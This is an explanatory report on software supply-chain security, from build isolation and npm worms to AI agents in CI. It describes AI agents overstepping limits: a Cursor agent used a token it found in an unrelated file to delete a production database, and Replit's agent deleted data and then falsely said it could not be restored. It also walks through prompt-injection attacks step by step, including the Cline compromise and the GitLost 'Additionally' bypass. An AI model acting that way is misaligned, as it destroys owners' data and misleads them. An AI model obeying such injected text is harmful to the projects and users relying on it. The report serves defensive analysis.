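| Separate build environment | reach the build machines with an ordinary office login | steal a login for the build environment |
| Disposable build machines | leave malware on a machine and wait for the next build | alter the template for new machines |
| Signed build records | pass off a package built elsewhere as official, if customers check | tamper with a build inside the official system |
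| Isolated builds (SLSA level 3) | use one build to alter another or to reach the signing key | take over the build platform |
| Parallel builds | release a program after altering only one build | put malicious code in the source that all the builds share |

### What remains of the federal rules

President Biden issued Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, after SolarWinds and other attacks. The order (Federal Register, 2021) directed the standards agency NIST to issue guidance on securing software development. The guidance was to cover separately administered build environments, multi-factor authentication, accurate records of where code came from, and formal statements from suppliers that they followed secure practices. For critical software, the order called for further guidance that included least privilege.

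The attestation requirement took longer. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain attestations from their software suppliers, and a standard form followed in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

Little of this is still compulsory for suppliers. In June 2025 President Trump dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal purchasing rules, though he did not revoke Executive Order 14028 (Crowell & Moring, *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements*). In January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the attestation requirement itself, calling the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" (Vought 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). Agencies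 must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may ask suppliers for the old form or a list of a program's components, but don't have to.

Vought had a point, since a signed form doesn't change what an intruder on a build server can do. But his memo gives no evidence that the forms failed to improve security, and it leaves suppliers without a common minimum standard. One agency may now require a separate build environment while another doesn't ask about it.

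### Shai-Hulud

npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub, which runs it, counts more than 30,000 packages published there each day. A developer who installs one package usually also gets several others that it depends on. Until version 12 of the npm program, a package could also include an install script that ran automatically on the developer's machine.

On September 14, 2025, GitHub learned of a worm called Shai-Hulud that spread through these scripts. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) traces it to maintainers' accounts that attackers had taken over. The worm spread in four steps:

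1. A developer or CI job installed an infected package, and npm ran its install script.
2. The script searched the machine for credentials, including tokens for publishing to npm.
3. The worm used a publishing token to release infected versions of other packages.
4. Other people installed those versions, and their tokens let the worm release more.

GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the Shai-Hulud worm. Unlike Code Red, which could infect only servers with a particular flaw, Shai-Hulud didn't need a flaw in npm, because the registry accepted new versions from anyone with a valid token. How far it could spread from one victim depended largely on how many packages the victim's token could publish.

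### Token limits and trusted publishing

GitHub began by restricting the tokens. It announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) that it would revoke all classic tokens, npm's older type, within five weeks. Developers can restrict the newer granular tokens to particular packages. Granular tokens could previously last indefinitely, but GitHub limited new ones to 90 days and let existing ones keep their expiry dates.

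GitHub had originally planned a seven-day limit. Even that would not stop a worm that publishes within minutes of finding a token.

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. A CI job proves its identity through the same kind of exchange as a keyless cloud login and receives a short-lived credential for publishing. The Python registry PyPI introduced this in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. Trusted publishing also helps outsiders spot attacks, because if a package suddenly stops using it, someone may have released the new version with a stolen token. GitHub notes that people investigate such changes.

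In May 2026, an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed the limits of trusted publishing. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attackers never stole an npm token. They used a pull_request_target workflow to put malicious files in the cache it shared with the release workflow. When the release workflow next ran, the malicious code took the job's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish compromised packages.

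The attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespaces of Mistral AI and UiPath.

TanStack's malicious packages had valid build records that named the correct repository and release workflow. Several reports described the records as SLSA level 3, but the SLSA project explains that npm's built-in records reach only level 2. It argues that a level 3 platform would have blocked the attack by preventing one build from altering another's cache. The project is defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because the attack depended on the shared cache. GitHub restricted that cache the following month.

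Outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. The malware had accidentally broken TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed even though they had published packages. TanStack's monitoring missed this. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack, but only because the attackers had made a mistake.

### Staged publishing

Eleven days after the TanStack attack, GitHub made staged publishing generally available on npm. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the build system submits a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This is an example of separation of privilege, the same principle that requires two keys to open a safe-deposit box.

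Suppose an attacker has taken over a project's release workflow, as happened at TanStack, but this project uses the settings that the consultancy Evil Martians recommends in *The secure way to release an npm package in 2026* (2026). These settings allow the workflow to stage packages but not to publish them, and they forbid publishing with tokens.

1. The malicious code takes the job's identity token and exchanges it for an npm credential.
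2. It tries to release an infected package with `npm publish`. The registry refuses, because this workflow may only stage packages.
3. It runs `npm stage publish` instead. The registry accepts the package but holds it in the queue, where users can't install it.
4. Releasing the package requires a maintainer's two-factor authentication. The second factor is on the maintainer's own device, so the malicious code can't get it from the build machine.
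5. The maintainer finds a version that nobody planned and rejects it.

Forbidding tokens matters because some npm tokens can skip two-factor authentication. If the project still accepted them, an attacker with a stolen token could publish directly and avoid the queue. In *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), GitHub says it expects to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027.

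An attacker might also try to change the package's settings to let the workflow publish again, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara might have edited the access list. GitHub planned to prevent this in August 2026 by stopping tokens that skip two-factor authentication from changing a package's maintainers or trusted publishing settings.

Staged publishing gives weaker protection when the maintainer is expecting a release. An intruder who tampered with a planned version, as at SolarWinds, could queue a package with the expected name and version number at the expected time. The maintainer can download and inspect the package, but the source code would look clean and the altered file might be one of hundreds. npm's *Staged publishing* also describes a new option to approve up to 100 packages with one two-factor check. This is convenient for projects that release dozens of packages together,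 but it makes careful inspection less likely.

Independent rebuilding would help with this problem. The SLSA project describes outside groups that rebuild open-source packages from the same source code on their own machines. If a package's builds are reproducible, a difference between the two builds can reveal tampering. SolarWinds similarly compares its own builds.

### Install scripts

Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, makes it harder for a malicious package to infect the computers of people who install it. It runs install scripts only if the developer has approved them, and it stores the approvals in a project file. By default, it also refuses packages that come from Git repositories or other web addresses instead of the registry. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults like these.

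The change blocks the method that both Shai-Hulud and the TanStack malware used to start running. A malicious package can still do harm, but only when someone runs a program that uses it. Some packages need their scripts to install properly, so the new default can break builds until developers approve those scripts.

### Waiting periods and author signatures

GitHub also introduced two delays in the summer of 2026. If someone changes the email address of a high-impact npm account or uses a recovery code, the account becomes read-only for 72 hours, which gives the owner time to respond to a takeover. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the packages a project uses, now waits until a new version is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates.

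InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports a dispute about these delays on the discussion site Hacker News. One commenter, datakan, thought three days was far too short, because a maintainer might be ill or traveling, and preferred 30. Another, lrvick, argued that the 72-hour freeze would make no difference to an attack he had shown was possible. He had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, and could then have reset the author's password and sent code to about 70,000 companies. An author who no longer reads that email would probably not notice the freeze.

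lrvick wanted authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. He said npm had rejected proposals to support this for a decade. acdha replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can release updates and because updates take time to reach users. If attackers control the build system, acdha wrote, "it'll merrily sign the compromised packages as well".

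The SolarWinds attack supports acdha's objection, since the company's normal process signed the backdoor. But the objection is strongest when the build system can use the signing key. If the author kept the key on a separate device and users' software checked the signature, someone who took over the author's npm account could not sign a new version, so lrvick's attack would fail. The author might still sign a tampered build by mistake, just as a maintainer might approve one in the staging queue.

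A delay helps only if someone finds the malware before the delay ends. Outsiders found the TanStack malware within 20 minutes, so a three-day wait would have protected projects that updated only through Dependabot. The same wait would not have helped Orion's customers, because the backdoor went undiscovered for about nine months.

On npm, GitHub scans every new version and has a person check suspected malware before removing it, since even a 1% error rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. A waiting period gives GitHub time to finish these checks. Another commenter, insanitybit, added that a delay is still useful when attackers disguise their code in ways the scanners don't yet recognize.

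Signatures and delays address different attacks, so npm could use both. The main practical difference is that signing requires each author to look after a key, whereas GitHub can impose a delay without any help from maintainers. npm has resisted signing partly because the extra work might discourage contributors.

Effort also helps explain which protections are on by default. The delays apply automatically, and developers get the block on install scripts by upgrading to version 12. Trusted publishing and staged publishing offer stronger protection against unauthorized releases, but they remain optional, and InfoQ describes their adoption as uneven. Only a package's maintainers can turn them on, so a company that depends on hundreds of packages has to rely on each package's maintainers to do so.

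## An AI agent that deleted a production database

In nearly every case so far, an intruder used excess permissions to do damage. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent did so while working for the permissions' owner, PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it took nine seconds to delete the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and the backups were lost too.

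The best evidence comes from two opposing sides. The founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when he still believed that three months of data were gone and had already contacted lawyers. Railway, which hosted the database, replied on April 28 with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

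### Whose credential it was

According to Crane, the agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. It searched for the token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send Railway commands, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production data.

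Crane and Abdelwahab both identify the credential the agent used as a Railway token, and both reproduce the command, which goes to Railway's own address. That single request removed both the database and the backups, so the agent took no second step to find the backups. Some later accounts name a different provider. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key and went looking for the backups after deleting the database. Smith's article draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells software for managing machine credentials. Railway would have had good reason to mention an AWS key if there had been one.

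The press also mixed up the companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which is a separate company.

Crane and Railway disagree about how far PocketOS could have restricted its token. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that a project token could cover just one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest kind.

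Railway is right that narrower tokens existed. A customer called pascal was discussing project tokens on its forum long before the incident. But Crane is right that tokens could not be limited to particular operations. An August 2026 version of Railway's guide for AI agents still distinguishes its API tokens by which resources they can reach, not by what they can do there. PocketOS could not have created a token that only managed domains. If the domains belonged to the production system, even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

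Both sides agree on why the token's permissions were so broad. Crane says nothing warned him when he created it, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

### Where earlier remedies would have helped

The table follows the incident step by step and matches each step with a remedy from the earlier cases.

| Step | Earlier remedy | Likely effect |
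|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses deletion as a way to fix a login problem | none | permissions don't control what an agent tries to do |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | no stored key within reach | no deletion, unless the agent found another key |
| Railway accepts a domain-management token for a deletion | a token limited to its purpose | no deletion, but Railway sold no such token |
| Railway deletes the volume immediately | a delay on deletion | a short outage, because Crane noticed within minutes |
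| The backups disappear with the volume | backups under a separate identity | an outage, followed by a restore from recent data |

A week before the deletion, Railway had announced a remote server that let agents work without a stored key. The server uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The customer approves the connection in a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token. This resembles keyless authentication in CI and has the same weakness, which is that an old token left on the disk still works.

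Railway also had a delay, but only for deletions that people made in its dashboard. *Changelog #0252* (2025) had introduced a 48-hour period in which customers could restore a volume deleted there. For the next eight months, deleting a volume through the API remained immediate and final. Abdelwahab explains that build pipelines and scripts relied on the API to simply do what they asked. That is understandable, but it left programs without the protection that people had, even though people could see what they were deleting.

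Railway's documentation already warned in February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Months before the incident, a customer had raised the same concern on the company's forum, in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. A copy stored elsewhere would have survived if no file on the developer's machine contained the login for it.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while renters were arriving to collect cars. On Sunday, two days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered everything. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes. They were counting from when they got in touch with each other,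 so this doesn't contradict Crane's complaint that he had waited more than 30 hours for an answer.

Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who don't configure any, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data. Either way, the data survived because the token could not delete every copy.

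PocketOS could hardly have counted on that. Ten days earlier, another Railway customer had asked for help after overwriting three months of data (mihaelgirotto01-ai, *Volume accidentally overwritten*, 2026). Railway's support bot replied that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves.

### What Railway and Cursor changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and delayed the deletion of the backups too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) ties the change directly to this incident. Every customer got the change within days, without having to turn it on. That is unusual among the cases here, where existing customers of Google, AWS and GitHub mostly kept the old behavior. A delay is probably easier to impose than a narrower permission because scripts that delete volumes keep working.

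When a customer lost a database in May, a reply to muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) indicated that the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. An October version of Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It recommends offsite exports, which customers have to set up themselves, as the only copies that survive the loss of the volume or project.

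Cooper also promoted Guardrails, a feature Railway had released three weeks before the deletion. At the time, it could stop ordinary team members from creating public web addresses or public network proxies, but neither restriction would have prevented the deletion. Railway promised to make the token levels clearer, and connections through its OAuth login can now be given viewer, member or admin access. A viewer connection should prevent an agent from deleting anything, but only if the agent can't find a token with more access.

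Cursor made two relevant changes, though neither announcement mentions PocketOS. The first, in May 2026, was a mode called Auto-review. Suppose an agent in this mode issued the command that deleted Crane's volume. Unless the user had put the command on a list of approved ones, Cursor would try to run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default can connect only to a list of common developer sites. Railway's API isn't on that list, so the command would go to a second, smaller model, which would compare it with the user's request. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so this model would probably block the command and tell the agent to find another way.

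Auto-review may not stop every harmful action, because Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users that the feature is "not a security boundary". *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. These figures show that Auto-review is convenient, but not how many harmful actions it lets through, which a company with a production database would want to know. New users get Auto-review by default, but existing users have to switch it on.

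Asking a person to approve every command isn't clearly an improvement, since Anthropic found that users of its own coding agent accept 93% of such requests. Crane doesn't say whether his copy of Cursor was set to ask for approval.

The second change came on October 1. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a new setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project. By default, the agent can still read them without asking. The setting might have kept the agent from reading PocketOS's token, but only if the file containing the token was outside the project folder, and neither Crane nor Railway says where it was.

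### Damage without an attacker

Many remedies in the earlier cases, such as AWS's second metadata service and rules that accept a key only from listed addresses, make a credential harder to steal or less useful to a thief. They would not have helped PocketOS, because the request came from the company's own machine, with a valid token, through software the company had chosen to run. There was also no sign of prompt injection.

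Nobody had asked Crane's agent to delete anything. It was working on a task in staging, ran into an obstacle and chose the deletion as a way around it. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, overwrote the billing file because a user typed the file's name. An ordinary script in the agent's position would have stopped with an error, because it uses only the credentials its author gave it. If only scripts run on a machine, a forgotten token there is harmless until an intruder arrives, but an agent can find the token and use it during normal work. Researchers have since begun to test how often agents choose more powerful tools than a task needs.

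Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had wrongly assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterward and can make it plausible whether or not it is accurate. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them, so it didn't literally cover deleting a Railway volume. Though angry at both vendors, Crane rightly concluded that instructions to a model are only advice and that enforcement has to sit in the token system and the API.

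A similar accident had happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose agent builds apps that the company also hosts. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. It deleted his production database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's agent was already working directly on the production database, so it didn't need to find a token. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but its account-wide token worked in both.

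Other reports describe similar incidents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehavior includes an attempt to alter the structure of a production database. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

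Agents can also cause harm by exposing data. Smith relays a story from AppViewX's chief executive about an agent that was supposed to create a sample database for testing. It found an SSH key, logged in to another server and copied real customer data, including personal information, to a place where the whole team could see it. The anecdote deserves some caution because AppViewX sells protection against this, the company in the story is anonymous, and Smith got PocketOS's credential wrong in the same article.

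This evidence isn't enough to calculate how often AI agents cause such damage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists PocketOS as incident 1469, based on three reports. Such a database gains entries when journalists cover incidents, and it misses companies that restore a backup and tell no one. Anthropic's log could allow a better estimate for one company, but the examples Anthropic has published from it don't show how many tasks its agents completed without trouble.

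## AI agents working inside CI

PocketOS's agent was working for a developer at the company, but many projects also run agents inside GitHub Actions, where a stranger's bug report can start one. These agents get the same runner, job token and triggers as any other workflow, so the remedies from the earlier CI cases should apply to them almost unchanged.

A typical task for an agent is sorting bug reports. When someone opens an issue, the agent reads it, searches the code and older issues, picks a label and posts a comment. Other agents review pull requests, investigate failed builds or update documentation. GitHub recommends ordinary workflows for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for work that needs interpretation. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that more than 10,000 public workflows used Anthropic's Claude Code action in early 2026.

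An agent that sorts bug reports has to read them, and on a public project anyone with a GitHub account can write one. A pull_request_target attack requires the workflow to run a file that the attacker supplied, but with an agent, a sentence of prompt injection may be enough. *GitInject* (2026) applies the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to these agents, which read untrusted text, have access to private data and can send information out.

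### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on every new issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan found a way to use this workflow to compromise Cline's releases and reported it privately on January 1. He got no useful reply to several messages, so he published the details in *Clinejection* on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

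The maintainers had followed some of the usual advice. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job token could only read the code and write to issues. The job also had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, which, as Willison notes, limited what a prompt injection could do directly. But the agent could run shell commands, and Khan showed how an attacker could get from there to the publishing credentials:

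1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package. The workflow copies the title into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package, and the package's install script runs the attacker's code on the runner. Claude did this every time Khan tried it on a copy of the repository.
3. The code pushes legitimate files out of the cache that the repository's workflows share, and puts malicious ones in their place.
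4. The nightly release workflow loads those files, and they steal its publishing tokens.
5. The attacker uses the tokens to publish an ordinary release, because the tokens for nightly test versions work for those too.

Someone probably did this before Khan published. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* identifies the attacker's entry point as an issue opened on January 28 whose title contained the same kind of instruction. Khan had also noticed odd failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that looked like the effect of a tampered cache.

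Cline then deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials, leaving the exposed one active. The maintainers checked npm's page for the organization's tokens and saw none, but that page did not list the exposed token. On February 10 an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered that it had revoked everything.

On February 17 someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, to the user's computer. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that the release reached roughly 4,000 systems in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. Cline calls the payload benign, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have used the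 same token to put malware on those computers.

The table shows the permission at fault at each link and a change that would have broken the chain there.

| Link | Permission at fault | Narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | any GitHub user may trigger it | only known contributors may trigger it |
| The agent runs the stranger's code | shell access | tools for reading and labeling only |
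| Malicious files reach the release workflow | write access to the shared cache | a read-only cache |
| The release workflow runs them | cached files allowed beside publishing tokens | fresh downloads for every release |
| A nightly token publishes an ordinary release | one publisher and package for both | a separate publisher and package for nightly versions |
| The npm token survives the cleanup | publishing with a stored token | keyless publishing, with tokens forbidden |

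The first change would have defeated much of the purpose, since public projects get bug reports from strangers. Removing the shell would have been much less disruptive, because an agent can read an issue and choose a label without one. GitHub made the third change itself in June 2026.

Cline's narrow job token did not help because it restricted neither the shell nor the cache. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara, the list of permissions left out part of what the job could do. The job could also affect another workflow that later used its files.

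The last row is the most frustrating because Cline already had two protections. StepSecurity found that legitimate releases came through trusted publishing, while version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no build record. Cline's release process also required a maintainer's approval. Neither protection stopped the release, because npm still accepted the token from anyone who held it. Staged publishing, which npm introduced three months later, would have had the same gap unless Cline had also forbidden tokens.

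### A reviewer that refused

Less than two weeks after the unauthorized release, hackerbot-claw, the account that attacked Trivy, tried to plant instructions for a Claude-based reviewer in the ambient-code/platform project. It opened a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude reads before it starts work. According to Sharma, the new text told Claude to alter the project's front page, commit the change, and comment that the pull request was ready to merge. The workflow loaded the pull request's copy of the file and ran with a job token that had write access to the code.

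Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the attack, refused to comply and warned the maintainers. The account tried again with instructions written to look like ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused those too. The day before, two issues contained instructions for Datadog's sorting agent to label every open issue and to edit the file that lists who must review changes, and Claude ignored both.

The refusals are encouraging, but Cline's agent had obeyed a stranger's instruction in every one of Khan's tests. Both the models and the instructions differed, so this was not a controlled comparison. Text that tells an agent to ignore its rules is much easier to recognize as an attack than a request to install a missing helper, which looks like a normal part of the job.

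Four refusals are also weak evidence of how often attacks on a model succeed. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimates from early 2026, which put an attacker's chance of at least one success at 21.7% in 100 attempts against Opus 4.6 and 58.4% in 10 attempts against the smaller Haiku 4.5. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.24% for Opus and 8.4% for Haiku. Even Haiku would then refuse four attempts in a row about 70% of the time, so maintainers who saw four refusals could not tell which kind of model they had.

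Real attempts aren't independent, which probably makes defense harder. An attacker can study a public workflow file, test different wordings on a private copy and send only the one that works. Khan did his testing this way. Such testing doesn't help an attacker get around a missing permission, because no wording can make a job use access it doesn't have.

The ambient-code workflow limited Claude to four commands, for viewing pull requests, comparing their changes, commenting on them and listing issues. Claude therefore could not have altered the front page or committed anything, even if it had been deceived. Sharma's article describes this limit but calls Claude's detection the only defense that held in the campaign. Only Claude's refusal prevented it from posting the false approval, because the workflow had to let a reviewer comment.

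A tool list can also allow more than it appears to. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but not from the environment of its file-reading tool. An agent allowed only to read files could therefore open a system file containing the job's environment variables, including the key for Anthropic's service. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft advises treating any workflow that reads text from strangers as high-risk if it also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to send information out.

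### GitHub's read-only agent

GitHub's Agentic Workflows system, which entered public preview on June 11, 2026 (GitHub, 2026), does not rely on the model to refuse. A developer writes the agent's task in plain language below a short block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub and no secrets. Even the key for the language model stays outside the container, in a separate program that passes the agent's requests to the model provider. A firewall lets the agent connect only to approved addresses.

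The agent can't label an issue or post a comment itself. It submits a request, which GitHub calls a safe output, and the system stores the request until the agent has finished. A second job, with its own narrow write permission, then carries out the requests that pass a series of checks. This is much the same split as the one recommended for testing strangers' pull requests.

The agent's input is also filtered. GitHub's *Example* explains that on public repositories the agent by default sees only content from people and bots the project trusts. This would keep most attackers' text away from the model, but it would also hide most bug reports, so a project that wants an agent to sort them has to loosen the filter.

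### One bug report, step by step

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) gives the settings for a simple sorting agent. The agent may read issues and request a comment and labels from a list of seven that includes "bug" and "question". Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes when it opens large files, and ends the report with a paragraph telling the agent to close every other issue and send its model key to an outside website. Suppose the agent is fooled. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages the report would go through.

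1. **Cleaning.** Before the agent starts, GitHub's software disables HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and stops user names in the text from sending notifications. The planted paragraph is plain English, so it stays.
2. **Reading.** The agent reads the report and follows the paragraph. It finds no model key in its container, and the firewall would block the outside website anyway.
3. **Proposing.** The agent has no way to request the closing of an issue, because the settings don't include that output. It can request the label "bug" and a comment.
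4. **Screening.** A separate job gives the requests to another AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
5. **Checking.** Ordinary code confirms that "bug" is one of the seven labels and that there is only one comment, and removes anything that looks like a credential.
6. **Writing.** A job that can write to issues adds the label and posts the comment.

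The stranger gets a correctly labeled bug report and a comment. The screening agent is probably the weakest of these checks, since by default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent and reads text that the stranger may have influenced. The limits on labels and comments don't depend on any model's judgment. Apache's CloudStack project has adopted almost the same arrangement, with settings that allow one comment and three labels.

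Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools from the runner, and GitHub describes keeping secrets away from them as a trade-off between security and usefulness. GitHub lets the agent read most of the runner's files but hides selected folders. This is safer than Cline's arrangement, but it depends on someone choosing the right folders to hide.

### Copilot and the job token

Agents in CI also need a credential to use the language model. Until June 2026, a workflow that used GitHub's agent, Copilot, needed a personal access token. Trivy's attacker gained control of the project through the same type of credential. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that Agentic Workflows could use the job token instead. On July 2, GitHub (2026) extended this to Copilot's command-line agent in ordinary workflows.

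A developer now needs only two permissions for an agent that summarizes changes to the code:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
  copilot-requests: write
```

The second line lets the job send requests to Copilot, which GitHub bills to the organization. A thief who copies this token can read the repository and run up a bill until the job ends. But personal access tokens from the old arrangement still work until they expire or somebody revokes them.

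The change replaces the credential but does not confine the agent. GitHub warns in its documentation that running Copilot directly in a workflow step gives it broad access to the job's environment, and that workflows started from forks are especially at risk. GitHub's example also turns off Copilot's confirmation prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. For most automation, GitHub recommends Agentic Workflows, which separate reading from writing, but a developer who adds the two lines to an existing workflow does not get that separation.

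### Harm through a permitted output

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that an agent could leak private data using only the access its owner had given it. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the attack, GitLost. Noma tested an agentic workflow that read newly assigned issues and replied in comments. The workflow could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers used an issue in a public repository to request the contents of a private file, and the agent posted them in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had prevented this until the researchers began part of the request with "Additionally".

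The agent stayed within its permissions, which let it read the file and post comments. The output checks are much better at recognizing a password than a paragraph that should have stayed private. The simple remedy for this leak is to remove the agent's access to private data. A public sorting agent has to read strangers' reports and usually has to reply, so that access is the part of the trifecta it can give up. The ordinary job token works only in its own repository, so someone had presumably given this workflow a broader credential. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers say that no code fix exists, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow text.

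GitHub has a setting that limits which repositories an agent may read. The example in its documentation uses `myorg/*`, which covers every repository in an organization. The example also lets the agent read text only from trusted authors, but a sorting agent has to relax that rule. A maintainer who copied the wildcard and relaxed the rule could recreate the conditions for GitLost, much as a wildcard in a cloud trust rule lets in forgotten repositories.

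Smaller outputs, such as labels and comments, can also do harm. A sorting agent might label a report of a serious security flaw as a question, either by mistake or because of an attack, and nobody would look at it for weeks. A comment might recommend a command that deletes the user's files, and readers may trust it because it appears under the project's name. The checks would accept both, since the label is on the allowed list and the comment is within the limit.

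Labels can also control what other agents do or see. GitHub suggests using a sorting agent to gate other agents, including ones that change code. It also lets projects use certain labels to approve content that the filter would otherwise hide. If a sorting agent is allowed to apply such a label, a stranger who fools it can get text to an agent with more power. The maintainer therefore has to know what each label triggers before adding it to the permitted list.

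Some permitted outputs can do much more than add a label. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes an experimental output that merges pull requests once they pass the project's rules. It also notes that the configuration determines whether a person reviews an action first. An agent with this output still has a read-only token, but its request can add new code to the program.

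## What the cases share and which lessons carry over to agents

The table compares the main cases. For each one, it lists the first change that limited what the software could do, leaving out patches for individual flaws.

| Case | Surplus authority | Incident | First remedy | Default since | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows services | near-full control of the machine | Code Red, 2001; Blaster, 2003 | weaker built-in accounts | 2003 for the web server, 2004 for RPCSS | other vendors' services that name no account |
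| Google Cloud default account | read and modify a whole project | no single incident | no automatic Editor role | 2024, new organizations | older organizations |
| AWS machine roles | a firewall could read customer files | Capital One, 2019 | version 2 of the metadata service | 2023, quick-start launches | older machines, broad roles |
| Cloud keys in CI | every step of a job could read them | Codecov, 2021; CircleCI, 2022 | keyless authentication | still optional | keys nobody has deleted |
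| GitHub job token | write access to most of a repository | no single incident | a permissions list in the workflow | 2023, new accounts | older organizations |
| Strangers' pull requests | secrets in the same job as a stranger's code | Trivy, 2026 | checkout refuses a fork's code | 2026 | workflows started by comments |
| SolarWinds build server | none obvious | Orion, 2020 | parallel builds | no general default | companies that build only once |
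| npm publishing | lasting tokens for many packages | Shai-Hulud, 2025 | 90-day limit on new tokens | 2025, new tokens | projects that still accept tokens |
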